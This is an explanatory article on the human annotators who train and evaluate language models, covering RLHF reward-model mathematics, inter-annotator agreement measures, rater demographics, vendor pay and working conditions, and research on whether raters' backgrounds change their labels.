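# Who rates AI systems: the expertise and demographics of human annotators, and their own use of chatbots

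## What do human raters do, and why does it matter who they are?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. After that stage, the model can complete a sentence about who was president in 2006, but it may then continue into unrelated scraps of web page. It needs further training to answer the question and stop, and much of the material for that training has come from people paid to write, compare and grade answers. The industry calls these people annotators, raters or labellers, more or less interchangeably. Developers use the raters' judgements both to train models and to evaluate them.

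The best-known way to shape a model with human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare a model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response raters would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors for it through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

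### The work itself

Those contractors wrote prompts, because few customers were sending instructions to the model yet. They also wrote example answers, known as demonstrations, for the model to imitate. The demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. Models now do most of this work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in September 2026, reports that strong models now write better answers at scale than most human writers, with some exceptions among the hardest problems. People still write prompts, along with tasks at the limit of what models can do.

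A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This is easier than writing a response, and people can often do it for answers they could not have produced themselves. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an early Anthropic interface used eight points, which rules out ties. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so a ranking of nine yields 36. When both responses are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one, and the model can still learn from the choice.

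Rating means judging one response at a time. The InstructGPT contractors scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it made up facts, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. OpenAI had also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

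A single mark reveals little about a long legal or financial answer, so some buyers commission checklists, or rubrics. For *PRBench*, a Scale AI project, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a response, weighted from +10 for something essential to −10 for an error that ruins the answer. One negative criterion penalises a response for discussing section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. A language model then marks the responses. Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, and Lambert gives examples of prompts that have a language model write the rubric too.

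Judging finished outputs in an evaluation is the most expensive work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, asked people from the relevant occupation to rank pieces of work without knowing which came from a human and which from a model. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a single comparison took over an hour to grade. The blinding was imperfect because a grader might recognise a model from its outputs. OpenAI's models often used dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

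### From a click to a score

Suppose a user asks for comments on a friend's business plan. Response A is blunt and response B is gentle, and a rater clicks on A. The interface may have recorded that A was only slightly better, but the usual practice is to discard the degree. What goes into the preference data is the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. (Meta's Llama 2 team did use the strength of preference in training; for Llama 3 the team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.)

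The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt with A and produces a score r_A, then reads the prompt with B and produces r_B. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters. During training, the penalty for each comparison is −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the other's, so each click trains the model to score the chosen response higher relative to the rejected one.

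Now let ten raters judge the pair, and let seven choose A. Writing d for the gap r_A − r_B, the total penalty is −7 ln sigmoid(d) − 3 ln sigmoid(−d). It is smallest where sigmoid(d) = 0.7, which gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Ouyang and colleagues interpret the gap as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. It measures how many people prefer A, not how much they care, so seven raters with a mild taste for bluntness outweigh three who find it cruel. If the developer takes a majority vote before training, even the seven-to-three split is lost, because the pair enters the data once as a win for A, as it would if all ten had agreed.

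In real datasets, a pair of responses may have only one judgement, so the 70% is never recorded. The reward model learns it from many similar comparisons, then applies what it has learned to responses that no rater has seen. The final stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, only the reward model's scores.

The 70% depends on the ten raters as well as on the responses. One group of raters might choose the blunt answer 90% of the time and another 40%. A pool with six raters from the first group for every four from the second gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and hence the gap of 0.85. With two from the first group for every eight from the second, the share for the same pair of responses falls to 50% and the gap to zero. If all the raters come from the second group, the gap is −0.41, and the reward model scores the gentle answer higher.

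The InstructGPT project offers a modest early test of how much real pools of raters differ in this way. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested how well the models predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgements were used in training. The drop is small, but all the raters came through the same two suppliers and passed the same screening test, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of raters. The paper describes the model as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its labellers and researchers.

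### Human labels as the measuring stick

Human labels have a second use as a gold standard, a set of answers treated as correct. Developers use these answers to score models, other raters, and automated graders that they would like to use in place of costly people. Buyers compare annotators' labels with their own, and an annotator who gets too many wrong may lose the work.

For GDPval, OpenAI trained a model to imitate its professional graders. The model agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the professionals agreed with one another. Agreement between humans thus becomes the standard for an automated grader, and how much it means to meet that standard depends on the quality of the human raters. A model that agrees with careless raters as often as they agree with each other has learned to grade carelessly. Where the gold label is wrong, a model that answers the item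 correctly loses a mark.

Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which raters give the same item the same label, is therefore one of the main checks on data of this kind. The raw percentage can flatter the raters, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, because people who both favour one label will often coincide by luck. Researchers usually correct for this. One widely used correction is Krippendorff's alpha, which its originator, the communication scholar Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, offers as a measure of how far one can trust data from several judges:

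α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than expected by chance. The formula for two categories in *RedactionBench* (2026) simplifies when every item has exactly two raters. D_o is then the share of items on which the two raters disagree, and D_e is 2 × n₀ × n₁ / (n(n − 1)), where n is the total number of labels and n₀ and n₁ are the counts of each kind.

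Suppose two raters label ten responses as safe or harmful and disagree on two, so their raw agreement is 80%. If they agree that four are safe and four are harmful, the 20 labels split evenly, expected disagreement (D_e) is 200/380 = 0.53, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. If they instead agree that all eight are safe, there are 18 safe labels and 2 harmful ones, D_e drops to 72/380 = 0.19, and alpha falls to −0.06. In the second case the raters never agreed that a response was harmful, so there is no evidence that they can recognise the same harms.

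Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Preference data seldom reaches these levels. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high. If either response is equally likely to win, that is about 0.45 after correcting for chance. Specialists with a checklist do somewhat better. Akyürek and colleagues had experts grade responses to 101 tasks on criteria meant to be objective, and found agreement of 0.59 between experts on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha for two raters. Two of the three language models they tried as judges reached about 0.60 against the experts, and the third reached 0.54.

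A low agreement score doesn't show why raters disagreed. They may have had vague instructions or too little training, or they may have clicked carelessly. In that case some of the labels are mistakes, and better instructions or better raters will raise the score. But raters may also have understood the question and held different views, as people do about whether a joke about religion is offensive. More training would then only teach them to hide their disagreement, and a majority vote would remove it from the data. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a developer who wants raters to reflect the range of views in a population should not expect them to agree much. Asking raters the same question twice helps to distinguish these cases, because those who change their answer are probably guessing, while those who repeat it probably hold a view.

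High agreement between raters needs as much care to interpret as low agreement, because raters can share a misconception, and two who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree closely.

### Where the raters come from

On an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a buyer posts small tasks, and crowdworkers choose which to do and are paid per task. This is quick and cheap, and on some simple tasks the pooled labels of several non-experts can match an expert's. The buyer usually knows little about a worker beyond their account's track record.

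A data vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor recruits and manages the annotators and sells the data they produce. Lambert describes a smallish contract, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches. The buyer deals with the vendor and may learn little about the individual annotators.

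For expert work, buyers look for hired professionals with verified credentials. GDPval required at least four years of experience in the occupation (the average was 14), and candidates went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. This category overlaps with the last one because vendors often do the recruiting. PRBench is Scale AI's own project, and OpenAI thanks its "vendor partners" for their help with GDPval.

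The raters researchers know most about are probably not the ones who most influence the most popular models. Crowdworkers are comparatively easy to study because anyone can post a task on an open platform and see who takes it. But Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

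A buyer can pay for a human judgement and not get the one it wanted. The rater may lack the necessary knowledge. Someone who has never practised tax law cannot tell whether section 355 belongs in an answer, and may choose the response that sounds more confident. Another rater may know enough but not represent the people affected, as when a few dozen contractors decide how blunt an assistant should be with all its users. How serious that is depends on whether raters are there to apply the developer's views, supply evidence or represent the public, a distinction Coyne draws. Other raters paste both responses into a chatbot and click on the one it picks. The dataset then gains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, just as it would if the raters had read the responses themselves.

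## Who are the people rating language models?

The most detailed public descriptions of the people who trained a well-known language model date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic published surveys of their annotators. The two surveys drew fewer than 200 replies in total. The annotation industry has since spread to dozens of countries, and most of what outsiders know about it now comes from vendors' publicity, surveys by unions and academics, and leaked documents.

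### The raters of 2022

OpenAI sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which apparently means four, four and three people. Seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean, had one person each. Of the 19 respondents, 14 were under 35 and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree.

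Since half the team didn't reply, its true make-up could have been quite different. The percentages imply that 18 people gave a nationality. Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of the team, if none of the other 22 was American, to 63%, if all of them were.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification, plus others through Upwork. The team had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers but thought their data was considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. That judgement kept most of the world out of the pool. Around 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks, while a larger general group mainly did red-teaming, which means trying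 to provoke a model into harmful responses.

| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, general (115 replies) | Anthropic, select (28 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The two companies' pools differed demographically from each other and from the world's chatbot users. More than half of OpenAI's respondents were Asian, while Anthropic's were mostly white. Only one of the 115 people in Anthropic's general group was Hispanic, compared with about one in five people in the United States. A single company's pool can also change a lot from one round of hiring to the next. The labellers for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American than the later group.

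Some of these annotators differed from the public more in education than in race. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid to attack its models. 79% were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the census figure of 32.9%. The tables in *LaMDA* (2022), a Google paper on an early chatbot, show that crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

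### A few people do most of the work

A demographic table counts each annotator once, however many comparisons they contributed to the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data. The project's datasets eventually grew to about 162,000 comparisons. If that share stayed the same throughout, the 20 workers made an average of about 6,500 comparisons each, or 4% of the total.

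The method of payment affected who did most of the rating. About half of the select workers came from Upwork and earned an hourly wage. The other half came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, so they had a reason to finish conversations quickly. They also took on more work, and in a typical week they produced 80–85% of the select group's comparisons. On average, a Mechanical Turk worker therefore had several times as much influence on the model as an equally qualified Upwork worker.

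Red-teaming was also concentrated, though less so. About 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what those workers thought to try.

Vendors have reasons to steer work towards their most productive people. Scale AI's *Investing in the People Behind Reliable AI* describes an "Oracle Program" that gives contributors with a consistent record access to priority projects. This is sensible quality control, but it means a platform's registered members may be a poor guide to whose judgements end up in the data.

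### Screening for agreement

Developers also narrow the pool when they hire people who agree with them. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses themselves, then favoured candidates who flagged the same material as sensitive and ranked responses in a similar order, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Such a test rejects careful candidates who hold different views as well as careless ones. Suppose the test has 100 items, and half the candidates would agree with the researchers on 80% of items and half on 70%. About 91% of the first group would score at least 75, compared with 16% of the second, so the first group would make up 85% of those who passed. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it tried to offset this effect by asking candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. It is unclear how much the test narrowed the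 actual pool. Labellers from the same suppliers who had not taken the test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the 72.6% among those who had passed it. Anthropic did not select for agreement, and its researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. It picked its select workers for the sophistication of their conversations, which probably favours the well educated.

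### From crowds to credentials

As models improved, developers needed raters who could tell whether an answer in chemistry or tax law was correct. AFP (2025) reports growing demand for knowledge of mathematics, chemistry and less common languages. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists who now train models through Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier and similar companies, some for $150 an hour or more. Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants.

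Many of these professionals took up rating because other work was scarce. They include corporate staff facing layoffs, writers without enough commissions and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Others have full-time jobs and rate responses in the evenings. Experts with little spare time are therefore less likely to be in the pool.

Scale AI's *Meet the Data Contributors Powering the AI Revolution* reports that 79% of US contributors to Outlier, the company's platform for training language models, have a bachelor's degree. It says this is more than triple the rate among US adults. That comparison looks inflated, because 79% is about 2.4 times the census figure that Anthropic used for its red team. The share is still well above the 64% in Anthropic's general group of 2022.

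An independent study of Outlier, published in October 2026, had similar findings. The sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec led it for DiPLab, a research group in Paris, with Reversing.Works, a technical team that investigates how platform companies' apps handle data. They spoke to 35 European contributors in 12 countries. According to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, more than half were under 30 and almost all had a bachelor's or master's degree. They earned an average of €1,214 a month from the platform, with individual earnings ranging from about €100 to more than €4,000. Many depended on Outlier for 70% to 100% of their income.

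News coverage of the study leaves out how the researchers found the 35 volunteers. All of them let the investigators examine their computers' network traffic, and people willing to do that may be more suspicious of the platform than most. Their experiences can show how Outlier treats its contributors, but 35 people are too few to establish the average age or income of its European workforce.

One contributor, a Spanish mathematician, described a typical task to La Nación. He receives a topic and writes a prompt on it. The model produces two responses, at least one of which must contain an error. He checks each response against the project's criteria, such as accuracy, tone and formatting, and chooses the better one. Such data depends on the rater's knowledge, because he has to write a question that the model gets wrong and then notice the mistake.

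### How many people are there?

Outlier advertises more than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries, to whom it has paid more than $600 million. News reports sometimes treat everyone registered as an active worker. For instance, Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that 900,000 freelancers perform tasks on the platform.

Outlier's own figures make this doubtful. If everyone registered had worked, they would have earned about $670 each since joining, which is less than the average participant in the DiPLab study earned in a month. Lower pay in poorer countries explains part of the difference, but many of the accounts have probably been used for little or no paid work.

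The person using a rater's account isn't always the person it is registered to. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European Outlier accounts. Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, so someone in the Global South can earn far more by working under a European identity. A rater listed as German may live on another continent. Adding up the vendors' totals can also count the same person more than once. AFP's report includes a Venezuelan who works on five platforms.

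Mercor instead reports that tens of thousands of people are active each week. A weekly count better measures how many people are supplying data at any one time, but this figure is still the company's own claim and can't be compared directly with Outlier's total.

### Pay and job security

Pay for the same kind of work varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026, rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In a typical line of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one.

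An advertised hourly rate doesn't show how much a worker will earn, however, because it doesn't specify how many hours of work there will be. The rate may not be firm either. Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’* reports that in 2024 Outlier sent a New York journalist several recruiting messages that promised first $21 an hour, then up to $40, then $25.

The fullest figures on what ordinary US data workers earn come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. For this study, AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them or their colleagues in depth. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

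Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer.

No register of US data workers exists from which to draw a random sample. People who had a grievance or were in contact with a union were probably more likely to take part, so the percentages describe only the 160 respondents. The sample is also not limited to people who rate chatbots. One interviewee, Kirn Gill II, rates the quality of search results for Google.

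Eighty-seven per cent of the workers surveyed said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. These are the workers' own impressions, with no check on their labels, but they suggest that some errors come from working conditions rather than a lack of ability.

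Outlier's bonuses create similar pressure. Le Bonniec told Reuters, citing his interviews with workers, that the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even working all 24 hours, a contributor would have only about seven minutes per task. He also disputed that contributors choose their own hours: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

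According to Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), the DiPLab report accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. At the same time, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow contributors as they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that contributors consent to its practices and know their rate before accepting a task, and that rates reflect skills, project and location (Reuters, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*).

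Whether annotators are employees is also disputed. The National's *AI data annotators are a ‘key enabler of AI growth’* (2025) describes a class action alleging that Surge AI deliberately misclassified its annotators as independent contractors and so denied them employees' protections. Their lawyers say the company also demanded unpaid training. The same law firm made similar allegations about Scale AI in 2024.

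The low end of the market is microwork, which consists of small tasks on open platforms. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports median earnings of €20 to €25 a month among 577 European microworkers surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Three-quarters earned less than €50 a month. People who rate for pocket money may approach the same task differently from people who depend on the work to pay rent.

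### Raters in low-wage countries

Most data labellers live in low-wage countries, according to the sociologist Antonio Casilli, co-director of DiPLab. He told AFP that they are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. His description covers all kinds of data work, including image labelling, so it isn't specific to the people who compare chatbot responses.

There is nonetheless good evidence that such workers have helped train language models. Eight of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave their nationality were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, has employed thousands of people in the Philippines and Africa, some of whom refined models for OpenAI and others. According to Inc., journalists found in 2023 that some Remotasks workers in developing countries had been paid late or not at all.

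India has long been the second-largest source of workers on Mechanical Turk. In a 2018 breakdown, 75% of the site's workers were in the US and 16% were in India. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) collected no demographic data from its own raters and still relies on that breakdown.

In Kenya, data labellers have formed an association, which AFP reports has 800 members. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) came from a collaboration with an African union of dismissed content moderators. The union's members object to their working conditions and lack of recognition, not to the work itself. Their testimony is first-hand, but they are in a legal dispute, and moderation exposes people to worse material than most rating does.

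Scale AI presents a happier picture, quoting Valeria, an actor and teacher in Peru who values fitting tasks around an artist's irregular schedule. Both accounts may well be true, since companies pick satisfied contributors for publicity and unions hear mostly from workers with complaints.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* and interviewed over 50 at length. Nearly all of them wrote prompts, evaluated responses or did other work on language models for Outlier and its competitors. Such interviews show that people on several continents do this work, but not how much of the data each region supplies.

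### Inside Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and tasks from an OpenAI project that is hiring hundreds of contractors. They read conversations that people have had with ChatGPT and rate possible responses.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard. The screen shows the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, but not the username. A summary of the user's previous ChatGPT requests may appear above the prompt, and it can include where the user lives. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses.

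Writing the summary makes the contractor settle on an interpretation before judging. This is hard because the person who asked the question isn't there to explain it. An instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that reflects the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person.

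Instructions like these still leave much to the rater's judgment. A contractor has to decide how much warmth is appropriate for a stranger, who may come from a place where people expect more of it or less. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so with a workforce in the hundreds, there are roughly a million or more users per contractor.

Contractors also see private details of users' lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a model that removes personal information before contractors see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. According to the guide, contractors should escalate any they find. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

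### What developers disclose

In 2022 the public could look up the age, sex, ethnicity and education of at least some of the people behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and Google published demographic tables for LaMDA's raters. Ouyang and colleagues also gave nationalities, the criteria of the screening test and long excerpts from the instructions. They even asked the labellers whether they enjoyed the work. (Most did, and 17 of the 19 respondents thought the pay was fair.)

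This openness did not become standard practice. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to organise red-teaming, notes that very few red-teaming reports document annotators' demographics. Recent papers on professional benchmarks such as GDPval do describe their graders, but mainly by occupation and experience. Those details help readers judge whether graders know their subject, which matters more than their age when they grade a legal memo. They are less useful for judging whether the people who decide how warm a chatbot should be resemble its users.

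The instructions for Project Lily and the rough size of its workforce became public through a leak, not a report on a model. When model reports leave out such details, confidentiality rules make it hard for anyone else to provide them. The Spanish mathematician on Outlier would not give his name because the platform's terms forbid sharing confidential information. In the US, AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain of restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

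Even a complete census of Outlier's contributors would not reveal who rated the responses for a particular model, because the platform has supplied data to Meta, OpenAI and Google, and contributors move between projects with different entry requirements. Only the model's developer and its vendors have the records to identify those raters.

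## Do raters from different backgrounds judge differently?

Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's early preference data, and most of the OpenAI contractors who answered its survey were young graduates. These facts matter mainly if people from different backgrounds judge differently, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Several large studies have found that raters of different races, ages and countries give different labels to the same text, and that labels differ even more between raters with different beliefs. Others have found that a rater's background hardly helps to predict their labels, or that the differences between groups are no longer significant under a stricter statistical test. Most of these studies are about offensive language, which researchers favour because people disagree about it so much.

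### Racist beliefs and toxic posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments for *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first, 641 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were inoffensive and written in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at anyone. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, such as whether hate speech does harm and whether racial inequality exists.

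On the anti-Black posts, raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than race or gender did. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, or about 26% of the variance in raters' average ratings. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. Because only 13% of the raters were Black, race accounted for about 1% of the variance, while gender accounted for about 2.5%.

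The correlation with beliefs should be discounted somewhat because it partly measures the same opinion twice. One of the five posts played down anti-Black racism as not "that big of a deal", and the scale of racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality. Someone who agrees with the post will therefore score high on the scale and find the post inoffensive.

Black and White raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, which surprised the researchers.

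The second experiment was closer to ordinary annotation work, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. This time the analysis adjusted for some raters being harsher overall. Raters with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the association was weaker, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did. Neither the raters' race nor their gender had a significant effect on ratings of anti-Black posts.

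### A sample that mirrors the United States

Sap and colleagues' raters were mostly White and mostly liberal. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used Prolific to recruit a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on four tasks.

In one task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive). For the same comment, Black raters gave scores that were on average 0.18 points higher than Asian raters' and about 0.29 higher than White raters'. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's scores did not differ detectably. When 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, Black raters again gave higher scores than Asian raters, by 0.19 points. College graduates rated the same emails 0.15 points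 less polite than people with only a high-school education.

Raters also differed in a reading test, where they highlighted the part of a passage that answered a question. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest raters. Scores also differed by race, which Pei and Jurgens connect with unequal schooling in the US, though their survey could not test this explanation. Because these are differences in accuracy, a buyer can reduce them by testing raters.

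Pei and Jurgens's inference that White people probably made the comments' original offensiveness labels, in an earlier dataset, is weaker than it looks, because the number of raters in each group could explain the evidence for it. White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the original scores, while Black and Asian raters' averages correlated at only about 0.4. A sample that mirrors the US contains roughly six White raters for every Black one, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Agreement among all the raters was 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha. If that is roughly the reliability of a single rating, and everyone held the same views, an average of six would have a reliability of about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.66 for six raters would fall to about 0.42 for one.

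### Twenty-one countries

The largest cross-cultural study, Google's *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), had 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. The raters, who all said they read English well, each rated 40 online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Half received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. They also answered 36 questions about their moral values, such as how important they consider care for others or deference to authority.

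The researchers tested whether regions have distinct views by comparing agreement among people in one region with agreement between those people and everyone else. In Sub-Saharan Africa the two figures were 0.14 and 0.10, for a ratio of 1.36. North America's ratio was 1.31 and Western Europe's was 1.22. In the region that includes China the ratio was 1.00, so its raters agreed with outsiders as much as with one another. Grouping people by moral values instead of region produced a wider range of ratios, from 0.75 to 1.46.

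These ratios show that people in some regions share a view to some extent, but the agreement figures behind them are low. Even within a region, agreement never exceeded 0.14, only a little above chance. Two Nigerians or two Canadians who read the same comment would disagree almost as often as a Nigerian and a Canadian. The researchers had picked half the comments because earlier raters were split over them, which explains some of the low agreement.

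Comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania judged one hostile comment about transgender students offensive, while the other four regions had no such majority. Davani and colleagues point out that recruiting raters in different places could give a developer a very different dataset. But each region had only about four raters per comment. With so few raters and so little agreement, some regional majorities would have flipped if four other people from the same region had rated the comment.

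People in different countries may also use the rating form differently. Raters could mark a comment as one they did not understand, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. North Americans probably did not find English comments harder to follow. Perhaps raters elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. If so, some of the apparent difference in values comes from guesses.

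### The safety of chatbot replies

Unlike the studies above, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers chatbots, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke one of Google's into saying something harmful. In the more carefully balanced of two sets, 123 Americans each judged the last reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" counted as judging the reply unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 judged about 60% of replies safe, 33% unsafe and the rest uncertain.

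The dataset paper reports how much raters agree within each racial group, which doesn't show how much the groups' ratings differ. Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than raters in other groups did. White raters were the most likely to give their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. On differences between groups, the paper says only that some demographic traits influence perceptions of safety more than others.

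In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Xu, Derricks and colleagues later tried to predict the DICES ratings. They describe the influence of demographics on the ratings as minimal, and suggest that judgements of harm may be too complex for such broad categories to capture. The set's 36,400 ratings of whole conversations come from only 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 13 multiracial and 25 White raters, so a few unusually strict people could shift the average of any of these groups.

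### From groups to individuals

Even when two groups differ on average, guessing one member's view from the group's average can be a mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing raters' backgrounds helps a computer model predict their labels.

Orlikowski and colleagues started with a model that processed the text in the same way for all raters, then used a separate final layer to predict each rater's label. They then added layers shared by everyone in a demographic group, such as all women. If members of a group judged alike, these layers should have let the model learn about each member from the others' labels. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the change brought no significant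 gain. It also reports that Deng and colleagues (2023) analysed eight datasets and found that traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model on descriptions of the raters. Xu and colleagues report that it predicted labels better than models that saw only the text, but that the demographic details did not contribute.

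Demographic patterns are even weaker in tasks with less social content. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites Biester and colleagues (2022) for the finding that demographic traits do not consistently explain how people label word similarity, sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Biester and colleagues looked mainly at gender and found no significant differences between men and women across several tasks.

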